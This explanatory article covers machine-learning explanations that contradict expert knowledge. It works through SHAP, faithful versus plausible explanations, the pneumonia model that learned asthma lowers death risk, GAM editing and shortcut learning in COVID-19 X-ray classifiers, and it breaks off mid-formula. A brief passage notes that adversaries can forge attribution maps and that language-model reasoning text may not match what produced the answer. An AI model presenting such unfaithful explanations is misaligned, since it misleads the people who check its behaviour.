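# When machine learning models' explanations contradict expert knowledge

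## What does it mean for a model's explanation to contradict experts?

A machine learning model can estimate how dangerous a patient's bowel cancer is from images of stained tissue. A pathologist would expect the estimate to fall when healthy glands come into view, but *From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose estimate rises. The researchers moved the model's field of view step by step across a slide, and the risk score rose when normal glands entered the frame. A heat map of the areas that mattered most to the score highlighted the glands. They often found very high scores on glandular tissue elsewhere too.

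Conflicts like this one have occurred in medicine, chemistry, physics, games and language models. An explanation is any account of why a model gave an output. Someone may read it directly from the model, compute it with a separate method, or have a language model write it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) notes in its glossary that the word, as used in this field, generally concerns how a model works, not how the world works. Experts mostly know about the world, so an explanation can conflict with an expert's view without either being wrong.

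### How a model learns from examples

Most of these models start as a formula with many adjustable numbers. Developers collect past cases, each with features (the inputs, such as a patient's age or one pixel of an image) and a label (the outcome to predict, such as whether the patient had kidney disease). A training program repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference between the model's predictions and the labels. It can use any pattern that reduces this difference, but it cannot determine whether a feature causes the outcome, results from it, or merely tends to occur alongside it.

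In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) show how far a model's explanation can depart from medical knowledge, using simulated patients whose causes of illness they had set. Smoking raised blood pressure, which caused kidney disease. Age and diabetes each caused kidney disease directly. Diabetes also led doctors to prescribe insulin, but the data did not include diabetes. The data covered only hospital patients, and both old age and kidney disease put people in hospital. A model trained on 20,000 of these patients achieved a respectable AUC of 0.80 on 100,000 new ones. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

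This model's explanation describes the data correctly, but it would alarm a kidney specialist because older age lowered the predicted risk, insulin mattered most and smoking mattered least. Older people come to hospital for many reasons, so a younger patient on the ward is more likely to be there because of failing kidneys. Insulin stands in for a diabetes diagnosis, which is missing from the data. Smoking adds little once the model includes blood pressure. Carriero and colleagues suggest that the reversed age effect could be worth keeping if the model will be used in similar hospitals.

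### Kinds of explanation

People can understand some models by reading them directly, such as a short decision tree, a points score, or a generalized additive model (GAM), which sums one curve per feature so that a reader can see each feature's effect on a graph. This gets harder as models grow. Most readers can't follow a regression with hundreds of features, and Carriero and colleagues regard the line between "glass box" and "black box" as subjective. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, add that somebody still has to check the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". Researchers had made this claim about attention weights, which set how strongly a language model draws on each word, before later work cast doubt on them as explanations.

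For models that nobody can read directly there is feature attribution, which gives each feature a score for its contribution to one output. The best-known family of methods, SHAP, goes back to a problem in game theory: how to divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed letting the players join one at a time, in every possible order, and paying each the average of what they add on arrival. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this rule, with features as the players and the model's output as the payout. The score of feature *j* is

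$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq M\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *M* is the set of all *m* features, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *j*, and |*S*| is the size of that group. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The bracket is the change in expected output from also learning *j*, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) lists the properties that single out this rule. Two of them are that the scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output, and that a feature that never changes the expected output scores zero.

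Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, write out the formula for two features, which have only two possible orders. As an invented example, suppose a model predicts the risk of dying in hospital from two yes-or-no features, age over 70 and fever. Half the patients are over 70 and half have a fever, independently of each other, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the patients. The model gives a risk of 2% to patients with neither feature, 4% to those with fever alone, 6% to those over 70 without fever and 20% to those with both, for an average of 8%.

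Consider a feverish patient over 70, whose predicted risk is 20%. Someone who knew only the age would expect 13%, the average of 6 and 20. Someone who knew only about the fever would expect 12%, the average of 4 and 20. The scores, in percentage points, are:

- Age: ½ × (13 − 8) + ½ × (20 − 12) = 6.5
- Fever: ½ × (12 − 8) + ½ × (20 − 13) = 5.5

The scores add up to 12 percentage points, the difference between the average of 8% and this patient's 20%. The calculation is simpler for a linear model with independent features, where each feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average, φ*ⱼ* = β*ⱼ*(*xⱼ* − E[*xⱼ*]). If the coefficient for age is negative, a doctor will notice that every patient older than average gets a negative score for age.

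This example depends heavily on its features being independent, which real features seldom are. Aas and colleagues warn that methods which assume independence can give very wrong explanations, even of a linear model. Not knowing a feature can also be defined in more than one way, and the definitions give different scores when features are dependent. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such attribution methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of assumptions.

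A saliency map marks the parts of an image to which a model's output is most sensitive or most strongly attributed. The viewer has to work out what the relevant feature is there. Schirris and colleagues therefore class the map as a measurement, from which a person still has to form an explanation.

Counterfactual explanations show what would have had to be different for the model to give another output. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) formally defines a counterfactual for an input *x* as the closest other input for which the model's output changes. The explanation is therefore a changed case rather than a set of feature weights. *UniCoMTE* (2025) applies this approach to electrical recordings of the heart. Given a trace that a classifier labels abnormal, the method produces an altered trace that the classifier labels normal, and a cardiologist can compare the two.

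Language models can also state reasons for their answers. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes free-text justifications from chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its answer. Sun cautions that such text can be readable and persuasive without matching the process that produced the answer.

### Faithful and plausible

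That caution rests on the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what drives the model's output, and plausible if it agrees with what a knowledgeable person expects. An explanation can have both properties, only one, or neither, and the bowel cancer model provides an example of every combination.

The statement that the score rises where tumour cells mingle with fat cells is both plausible and faithful, because pathologists would expect it and the sliding-window experiments consistently confirmed it. The statement that healthy glands lower the score is also plausible, but it was unfaithful where Schirris and colleagues tested it. Healthy glands raised the score there, so the faithful statement is one that a pathologist would find bizarre.

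The researchers made up an explanation with neither virtue, in which tumour cells lower the score and lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, raise it. They gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, this explanation and a description of a tissue patch, and had it predict whether the cancer model scored the patch high or low. The AUC was 0.38 over 132 patches, worse than guessing, and 0.11 on the 29 patches with the most extreme scores. When the researchers corrected the explanation, so that tumour cells raise the score and lymphocytes lower it, the AUCs were 0.62 and 0.77.

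Even the sensible version was thus only partly faithful. Lymphocytes did raise the score in at least one place, and some of the shortfall may be due to GPT-4o's own weakness with medical images. Jacovi and Goldberg would expect partial success, because an explanation simplifies and so loses something. They would want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs.

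Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Their approval measures plausibility, which clinical researchers often seek. *Machine Learning for Predicting the Low Risk of Postoperative Pancreatic Fistula* (2025), a study of a complication of pancreatic surgery, states that its SHAP analysis aimed to validate the plausibility of the model's behaviour against established clinical knowledge. Agreement with that knowledge is reassuring about the model only so far as the SHAP scores are faithful to it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, and they imagine a judge who relies on one when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

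A contradiction with experts is by definition a failure of plausibility. Whether the explanation is faithful remains open.

### What a contradiction looks like

The easiest conflict to notice is an effect in the opposite direction from what experts expect, such as glands raising a cancer score or old age lowering the predicted risk of kidney problems.

An explanation can also contradict experts by showing that the model relies on an irrelevant feature. In the simulation, insulin ranked first though it had no effect on the disease. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) lists documented cases from medical imaging, including one in which scanner identity was enough to predict hip-fracture labels perfectly.

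It is harder for experts to spot when a model neglects an essential feature, because they have to notice an absence. In an attribution, the feature's score is near zero when it should be large. The neglect can also be visible from the model's outputs alone. *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) tested models on cases of gravely ill patients, constructed with the help of doctors. Many of these cases were of a kind that was rare or missing in the training data. Models that predict death in hospital failed to recognise 66% of the injuries in the test cases.

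Lastly, the model may have the right feature and the right direction but the wrong mechanism. A chest drain on an X-ray is good evidence of a collapsed lung because doctors insert drains to treat the condition, but a model that detects the drain finds patients who have already been diagnosed. A saliency map may not expose this problem. *Mask of Truth* (2025) raises the possibility that a model for detecting glaucoma, an eye disease, could focus on the correct region of the photograph without using the correct feature within it.

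### Where the fault can lie

None of these forms of contradiction is enough to identify its cause. There are five possible causes, and a single case can have more than one.

The data may record something other than what the expert has in mind. A doctor thinks of how dangerous an illness is in itself, while hospital records show how patients fared after treatment, so one model counted asthma as protective. *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis* (2026) discusses a model for which low blood potassium or sodium was an important predictor of gangrene of the gallbladder; 87.7% of the patients with gangrene had low levels of one or the other, against 48.1% of the others. The review points out that this association, which a surgeon may try to explain through body chemistry, may instead reflect how ill the patients were, how doctors had treated them, how that hospital took its measurements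 or when it drew the blood.

A contradiction can also mean that the model has learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the collected data but is not what the model was meant to detect. Researchers led by Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, deliberately produced shortcuts by training models on knee X-rays to predict whether patients abstained from beer or refried beans. The models did so with surprising accuracy, although a knee holds no trace of either. Brandon Hill, a co-author, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) that people want to assume such a model sees what a human with better vision would see. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) found that the same fault undermined classifiers for COVID-19 on chest X-rays.

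An explanation can also contradict experts because it is unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the model makes its prediction, and in that case the model itself may be sound. Sarpong and Commey say it is well documented that an adversary can produce almost any attribution map while barely changing the prediction. An expert who objects to such a map is objecting to something the model does not do.

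A faithful explanation can also be misread. The insulin score in the simulation correctly describes the model, but a reader who thinks it shows that insulin causes kidney disease might advise patients to stop taking it. That would not prevent kidney disease and would probably harm them. Suppressor variables, which are features unrelated to the outcome that improve prediction by cancelling noise in another feature, can lead to similar mistakes.

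Finally, the expert belief may be wrong or incomplete. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) recounts that neural networks could recognise patients' racial identity from chest X-rays, which nobody had known to be possible. Networks also predicted from knee X-rays how much pain patients felt. That prediction was a discovery, while the equally surprising refried beans prediction, also made from knee X-rays, was an artefact, so surprise alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

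*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 pairwise comparisons across 24 datasets and found that models with equivalent predictions can differ in their attributions, chiefly because they belong to different families of functions. An expert could therefore reject one model's explanation and accept another's even when the two models predict equally well.

How much weight an expert's objection deserves depends on the evidence behind it. "Expert knowledge" includes the conservation of energy, which generations of experiments support, and also the habit of ordering a certain blood test because the department always has. Much of medicine lies somewhere between the two. Experts also disagree with each other, so an explanation that contradicts one cardiologist may match what another expects. When clinicians rated the altered heart traces in *UniCoMTE*, their scores for sinus bradycardia,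 a slow but otherwise regular heartbeat, averaged 3.11 and fell into two clusters: they found some explanations clear and were divided on others. *UniCoMTE* attributes such splits largely to recordings whose label differed from the experts' own interpretation, and to clinicians applying different diagnostic criteria.

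## Why did a hospital model learn that asthma lowers the risk of death?

The model that linked asthma to a lower risk of death came from a project based at the University of Pittsburgh in the mid-1990s. The project aimed to save money by identifying patients with pneumonia, a lung infection, whom doctors could safely treat at home. The researchers had records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died in hospital. They trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

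One of the eight was a program that learned if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives a typical example, that a patient under 23 with blood oxygen above a certain level is at low risk. Another of its rules put patients with a history of asthma at lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) described this rule, and it has become the standard example of a model that contradicts medical knowledge.

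In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana recalls asking the project's doctors about the rule. They regarded asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia, but said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing trouble and seek help early. Hospitals treat them as high-risk patients and may send them straight to intensive care. The doctors thought this care might work so well that patients with asthma died less often than other patients.

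### Why the researchers withheld the neural network

The project's most accurate model was a neural network with about 600 adjustable numbers, and nobody could interpret it. Caruana and colleagues were certain that it had learned the asthma pattern too, since the rule learner had found it in the data. They could have repaired that one fault by retraining the network without asthma patients, removing the asthma feature, or relabelling every asthma patient as a death.

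The researchers worried about faults in the network that they did not know about. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive especially vigorous care, and the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home. The researchers therefore used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight and change it from negative to positive or to zero.

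By choosing a simpler model over the neural network, the researchers gave up less accuracy than the best-known figures suggest. Caruana and colleagues quote an AUC of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression. Those figures come from a second dataset of 2,287 patients, which Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) used in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* to predict severe complications and certain admissions to intensive care as well as deaths. In that study, the rule-based model scored 0.851 and the network 0.863, a difference that could be due to chance. Logistic regression had scored 0.828 when trained on fewer patients. The asthma rule probably came from the other dataset, because none of the 35 rules from this one uses asthma.

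The models were even closer on the 14,199 hospital patients. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) reports that all eight had error rates within one percentage point of each other. The readable models could still be hard to read, because the rule sets contained between 90 and 427 rules each and somebody had to find the asthma rule among them.

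The project's own papers do not report the asthma rule, so the account depends on what its members recalled later. No one ever found the rule in the neural network itself. The network was kept out of use because a different model trained on the same data had learned the rule. It was reasonable to infer that the network had learned it too, especially as logistic regression had picked up the same pattern, but models with equivalent predictions can still differ in what they rely on.

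### How treatment reverses a risk

The doctors' account is an example of treatment confounding, in which sicker patients get more treatment, so their recorded outcomes understate the risk they would face without it. To see how this can make a dangerous condition look protective, suppose that asthma doubles the risk of dying from untreated pneumonia, that intensive care cuts anyone's risk by 70%, and that hospitals give it to most asthma patients but few others.

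| Invented example | Without asthma | With asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death without intensive care | 10% | 20% |
| Risk of death with intensive care | 3% | 6% |
| Share of patients who receive it | 20% | 90% |
| Recorded risk of death | 8.6% | 7.4% |

The recorded risk is the average over treated and untreated patients:

- Without asthma: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 3% = 8.6%
- With asthma: 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 6% = 7.4%

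A model trained on these records would learn that asthma patients have about 15% lower odds of death than other patients, which is true in the records. If the hospital then sent its asthma patients home because the model rated them as low-risk, 200 in every 1,000 would die instead of 74.

The reversal requires a large difference in care. With these numbers, asthma looks protective only if more than about 81% of asthma patients receive intensive care. If fewer do, the model still shows asthma raising the risk of death, but understates the increase. A doctor reading the model would see an effect in the expected direction and have no reason to object.

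Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals does not reveal the problem. Ambrosino and colleagues counted an error when a patient classified as low-risk died in hospital. If the model classifies an asthma patient as low-risk and the patient survives because of intensive care, this scoring counts the prediction as correct. The project's clinicians wanted about 99% of the low-risk group to survive, and one set of rules achieved this while classifying 35% of the test patients as low-risk.

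Cooper and colleagues acknowledged in 1997 that they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The ideal data would come from randomly assigning patients to hospital or home, but they called this unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home. If the doctors were right about asthma, the assumption fails for patients who have it.

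### The same data in a readable model

By 2015 Caruana and colleagues had a kind of model that was both readable and accurate, and they trained it on the same 14,199 patients. Each patient had 46 features, ranging from age and pulse to blood tests and X-ray findings. The model is a GAM with added terms for pairs of features:

$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

The outcome *y* is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, so E[*y*] is the predicted probability of death, *p*. The function *g* converts this into log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so that the features' contributions can be added. Each *f*ⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a heat map for two features together. Every curve averages zero over the training patients, so a positive value means the feature raises a patient's risk above the baseline β₀, which corresponds to a risk of about 10%. Adding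 one point to the log odds multiplies the odds of death by 2.7, which would bring a patient at the baseline to a risk of about 23%.

The training program fits the single curves first and then looks for pairs of features that account for what the curves missed. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. The finished model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.854 without the pairs and 0.843 for logistic regression. Two much less readable methods, which combine many decision trees, scored 0.846 and 0.849. Caruana and colleagues list no score for a neural network on these patients, but *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) later found that GAMs predicted about as well as neural networks on the same records.

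The new model again learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, and it learned the same about a history of chest pain and about chronic lung disease. Nobody had noticed these other two patterns in the 1990s because the rule learner had produced no rules for them. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, reach a doctor sooner and receive more aggressive care. If the neural network had also learned these two patterns, fixing only its asthma error would have left them in place.

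The chest pain result may have a different explanation. Cooper and colleagues list the feature as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that is often a symptom of the pneumonia itself. Caruana supposes that people with a history of chest pain are already under medical care and watch their health closely. That would make sense for long-standing heart trouble, but less so for pain that began with the infection. The model's curve is the same in either case, so a reader has to know what the hospitals recorded to interpret it.

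Other curves looked odd because of how the database stored its numbers, not because of treatment or biology. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, and patients with a recorded breathing rate of zero were at low risk. The database used zero both for normal values and for values missing from the medical record. Caruana and colleagues found that it contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, so the model could not learn how risk varies across the range where most people's heart rates fall.

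### Jumps and reversals in risk curves

If treatment distorts risk, it may leave recognisable marks in a model's curves. Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement passes a round number, but the body doesn't suddenly change there. A sudden change in recorded risk at a round number therefore suggests that the treatment changed. Lengerich and colleagues built a method for finding these sudden changes.

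The researchers began with simulations in which they knew both the untreated risk and the rule for treatment. They tested four ways a treatment might help, each with doctors who followed a treatment threshold strictly and with doctors who followed it loosely, for eight cases in total. When doctors strictly followed a threshold that was too high, patients below it who needed treatment went without, so recorded risk rose up to the threshold and then dropped abruptly. When doctors followed the threshold loosely, the drop spread out into a hump, with risk highest at moderately abnormal values and lower for the sickest patients.

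Lengerich and colleagues wrote a test for each shape. The test for jumps replaces the step in a curve *f* with a straight line across the same interval, giving a smoothed curve *f̃*, and measures how much worse the smoothed curve fits the patients' actual outcomes:

$$T=\ell(f)-\ell(\tilde f)$$

where ℓ is the log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the outcomes are according to the model. A large *T* means that the data favour a real jump. The test for reversals looks for points where a curve switches between rising and falling. It ignores valleys, since many measurements have a healthy middle range with danger on both sides, and reports only humps. Refitting the model on 100 resampled versions of the data shows which features of a curve are likely to be noise.

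On the old pneumonia records, the model's predicted risk of death rose abruptly when systolic blood pressure fell below 80. Patients with more than 5 milligrams per decilitre of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, survived more often, although such levels indicate advanced kidney failure. In the model, a history of chest pain lowered the predicted odds of death by more than 30%, asthma by 20% (about −0.22 on the GAM's log-odds scale) and chronic lung disease by 18%.

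Lengerich and colleagues then studied three successive versions of a database from one hospital's intensive care units, together spanning about three decades. Some oddities faded over that time. For instance, sudden rises in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother, although one at 80 remained. An odd effect of sodium persisted in all three versions. Risk rose as blood sodium climbed above the healthy range of 135 to 145 milliequivalents per litre, as a doctor would expect, but fell again from 150. Patients above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145.

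The creatinine reversal grew stronger. In the newest version, which covers 76,540 hospital stays, risk was highest between 3 and 5 milligrams per decilitre and fell sharply above 5.

This newest version also recorded treatments, so the researchers could check whether care changed at the same test values as risk did. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients whose sodium was above 150. Their use of continuous dialysis rose sharply above a creatinine level of 3, and again above 6. This is better evidence than a plausible explanation offered after the fact, because the treatment records might not have matched the changes in risk.

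This still doesn't prove that the treatments lowered the risk. Very high creatinine is also common in people who have been on dialysis for years, and they may be in less immediate danger than someone whose kidneys have just begun to fail. Lengerich and colleagues say that establishing cause and effect will require studies that follow patients forward in time.

### Was treatment really the reason for the asthma effect?

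Nobody has published an equivalent check for asthma. None of the 46 features in the pneumonia data records a treatment or a stay in intensive care. Lengerich and colleagues used treatment records from another hospital, and those concerned sodium and creatinine. Caruana and colleagues state as fact that asthma patients usually went directly to intensive care, but Caruana later recalled the doctors saying only that hospitals probably admitted most of these patients at once, possibly to intensive care.

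All 14,199 patients were in hospital, so the asthma patients cannot have done better merely because doctors admitted them, which is part of the usual explanation. They may have received more intensive care once inside, or arrived at an earlier stage of the illness. Doctors may also admit people with asthma for milder pneumonia, as a precaution. The asthma patients in the data would then have been less ill from the start, and would have died less often even with identical care. Selection of this kind reversed the effect of age in Carriero and colleagues' simulated kidney patients.

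Later studies of other patients have often found the same pattern. *Differences between asthmatics and nonasthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection* (Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues, 2013) examined 1,520 patients in 75 British hospitals during the 2009 flu pandemic. Of those with asthma, 11.2% died or needed intensive care, compared with 19.8% of the others. Because intensive care counted as a bad outcome, it cannot explain the asthma patients' better results. They either were less ill or benefited from something that happened earlier.

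*Outcomes and risk factors with COVID-19 or influenza in hospitalized asthma patients* fits the doctors' account more closely. Patients with asthma went to intensive care more often than patients without it, needed a breathing tube about as often, and died at a lower rate. Drug treatment can also differ. In *Asthma in patients hospitalized with pandemic influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection*, an American study of the 2009 pandemic, 61% of patients with asthma received steroids by mouth or drip, compared with 29% of those without, while similar shares of both groups received antiviral drugs.

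Access to intensive care probably does not explain the whole difference, because patients with asthma can die less often even when everyone receives that care. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers 2,469 intensive care patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 21.6% of those with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. The figure was 35.3% among patients having an asthma attack, but there were only 17 of them, six of whom died.

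The evidence for pneumonia itself is less striking. Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues (2014) found that pneumonia patients with asthma were younger than those without it and had similar outcomes (*Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*). The related finding on chronic lung disease is also uncertain. In a Missouri study, *A Retrospective Analysis of the Effects of Pneumonia*, 16.5% of pneumonia patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease died in hospital, compared with 18.6% of those without it, but the margins of error overlap. Dusemund, Chronis and colleagues (2014) began from the position that the effect of such diseases was not well established (*The outcome of community-acquired pneumonia in patients with chronic lung disease*).

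None of these studies measures how asthma patients with pneumonia would fare without hospital care, which was the doctors' concern. Data from outside hospitals give some support to their belief. *Additive effects of coexisting respiratory comorbidities on overall or respiratory mortality* followed a national cohort and found that people who had asthma without chronic obstructive pulmonary disease died of respiratory causes at a rate 53% higher than people without asthma. People with both asthma and pneumonia had a 56% higher rate of death from all causes than people without asthma in general, so the pneumonia may account for that difference.

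The model was therefore probably correct that asthma patients in the old records died less often. Treatment is a likely cause, but early arrival and cautious admission could have contributed as much, and no one has measured their separate effects. The doctors' view that asthma makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous rests mainly on clinical judgement. Acting on that view was still sensible, because an asthma patient wrongly sent home could die, whereas an unnecessary hospital stay wastes money.

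### Right for an insurer, dangerous for triage

Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on what the model is for. Caruana gives the example of an insurer that wants to set prices and put aside money for the care of patients who will survive. The insurer needs to know how many asthma patients will die under the care they actually receive, and a model that includes the asthma effect will forecast this more accurately. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know what would happen without that care. In the invented example, the right answer is 7.4% for the insurer and 20% for the hospital.

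The model can estimate only the risk that matters to the insurer, which is the risk of death under existing care, because the records contain only what happened under that care. If hospitals began to act on its predictions, the model would become less accurate even for the insurer, because asthma patients would stop receiving the treatment that had made them low-risk.

The same gap affects estimates of how useful such a model would be. Cooper and colleagues calculated in 2005 that following their neural network's advice could save American hospitals about $1.5 billion a year. In their test data, the network recommended home treatment for 394 patients, 132 of whom had been in hospital. The calculation assumes that these 132 would have done just as well at home. They stated this assumption and called the results preliminary.

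A trial can test the assumption without randomly choosing patients to send home. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues proposed giving the model's advice to some clinicians, who could overrule it, but not to others, and comparing how their patients did. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial of this general kind, with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which a model that predicted deaths reduced hospital resource use without harming patients.

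### Editing the asthma term

Researchers can repair a GAM directly because each feature contributes a separate term. Caruana and colleagues describe how an editor can either set the asthma term to zero, so that asthma has no effect on the risk score, or redraw the term so that asthma raises the score. Each term averages zero, so removing one does not change the model's average score. Researchers can also constrain a model during training to match clinicians' judgment.

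Setting the asthma term to zero may not be enough. In the invented example, asthma patients' risk is about 0.16 points below other patients' on the log-odds scale in the records, but their untreated risk is 0.81 points above. A term of zero removes the false protective effect but still omits the added risk. The editor cannot get the 0.81 figure from the records and has to rely on other studies or expert judgement, so the edited model's accuracy depends on that source.

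Asthma also enters the model through another of its 46 features, the number of diseases a patient has, which counts asthma as one of ten diseases. A patient whose only other illness is asthma therefore has a count of one instead of zero, which raises the predicted risk slightly. Part of the negative asthma term may offset this increase. An editor who looks only at the asthma graph will not see the model's total response to asthma.

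Deleting the asthma feature from the data and retraining is riskier than editing the asthma term in a finished model, because features correlated with asthma can take over its effect during retraining. Editing the term leaves the other curves unchanged.

Wheezing, which is also among the 46 features, is an obvious candidate to stand in for asthma. To extend the invented example, suppose that 10% of patients have asthma, that 80% of them wheeze, that 10% of other patients do, and that wheezing itself has no effect on risk. Almost half of the wheezing patients then have asthma, and the recorded risk is 8.0% for patients who wheeze and 8.6% for those who don't. A model trained without the asthma feature would learn that wheezing lowers the risk. It would again underestimate the danger to asthma patients, and a doctor checking its terms would find no asthma term to correct.

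Caruana therefore advises keeping features like asthma in the data, using a readable model, and editing it after training. This works only for problems that somebody notices. The chest pain and lung disease effects were in the same records as the asthma effect, but went unnoticed for about twenty years.

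## Why do medical image classifiers rely on features no specialist uses?

Caruana and colleagues could find the asthma effect because asthma was a named feature in their data. An image classifier takes in tens of thousands of pixels and learns its own patterns from them during training. These patterns have no names, so a doctor cannot review a list of them and object to the odd ones. Someone has to search for those, or they go unnoticed until the classifier fails at another hospital.

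A medical image also records more than the patient's body. A chest X-ray usually carries a letter L or R, called a laterality marker, to identify the patient's left or right side. Contrast and sharpness depend on the machine and its settings, and *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that both can act as shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays. Staff also position patients differently between hospitals. A radiologist can't tell from any of these features whether the patient is ill, but a classifier can learn to rely on any that help predict the label.

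### When sick and healthy patients come from different hospitals

It helps to predict the label whenever hospitals differ in how many of their patients are ill. As an invented example, suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays. At the first, 300 patients have pneumonia, and at the second only 10 do. A model that can recognise the hospital and nothing else, and that scores every image from the first above every image from the second, has an AUC of

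$$\frac{300\times 990+\tfrac{1}{2}\,(300\times 700+10\times 990)}{310\times 1690}\approx 0.78$$

The denominator is the number of pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without. In 300 × 990 of these pairs, the patient with pneumonia comes from the first hospital and the one without comes from the second, so the model ranks them correctly. Pairs from the same hospital are ties and count as half.

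In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The network's AUC was 0.931 on the combined test images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Ranking patients only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images, so much of the network's combined score came from telling the hospitals apart. On X-rays from a third source, in Indiana, its AUC was 0.815.

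In the extreme case, every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, so a model can reach an AUC of 1 just by recognising the source. Joseph Janizek, who studied COVID-19 classifiers at the University of Washington, told the university's Allen School (2021) that this "worst-case confounding" lets a system learn to recognise datasets without learning any disease. Once a printed letter separates the two classes almost perfectly, training has little error left to reduce, and the network may never learn much about lungs. The usual remedies also fail. Some train a model to ignore an image's source, but if source and diagnosis always coincide, the model has to ignore the diagnosis too.

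### The COVID-19 X-ray study

In early 2020, few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were available, so researchers took positive images from wherever they could and negative ones from older archives. Several teams reported excellent results from classifiers trained on these images. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt classifiers of this kind and trained them separately on two datasets.

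| | Source of images | X-rays | Patients | Front-to-back views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset I, negative | One NIH hospital in the United States | 112,120 | 30,805 | 40% |
| Dataset I, mostly positive | Figures in publications and websites | 408 | 262 | 26% |
| Dataset II, negative | One hospital in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270 | 63,939 | 4.7% |
| Dataset II, positive | Several hospitals in the same region | 1,596 | 1,015 | 58.1% |

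Dataset I is modeled on the data used to build the published classifiers. The researchers expected Dataset II to contain fewer shortcuts, because both halves came from the same region and research teams with some of the same members had published them.

Whichever of the two datasets the classifiers were trained on, their AUC was above 0.99 on new images from that dataset but between 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee describe this as losing half of the performance, which makes sense if performance is measured from 0.5, the AUC of random guessing.

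A drop like this does not prove that a model uses shortcuts, because the disease might look different in the two datasets. Journals tend to print striking X-rays, whereas the Spanish positive images came from patients with positive laboratory tests, some of whose lungs may have looked normal. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, but the gap remained. It also remained when they replaced the network with simpler models, which some earlier work had suggested might be less prone to shortcuts.

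To find out what the classifiers used, they began with saliency maps. The method they chose, Expected Gradients, gives pixel *i* of an X-ray *x* the score

$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

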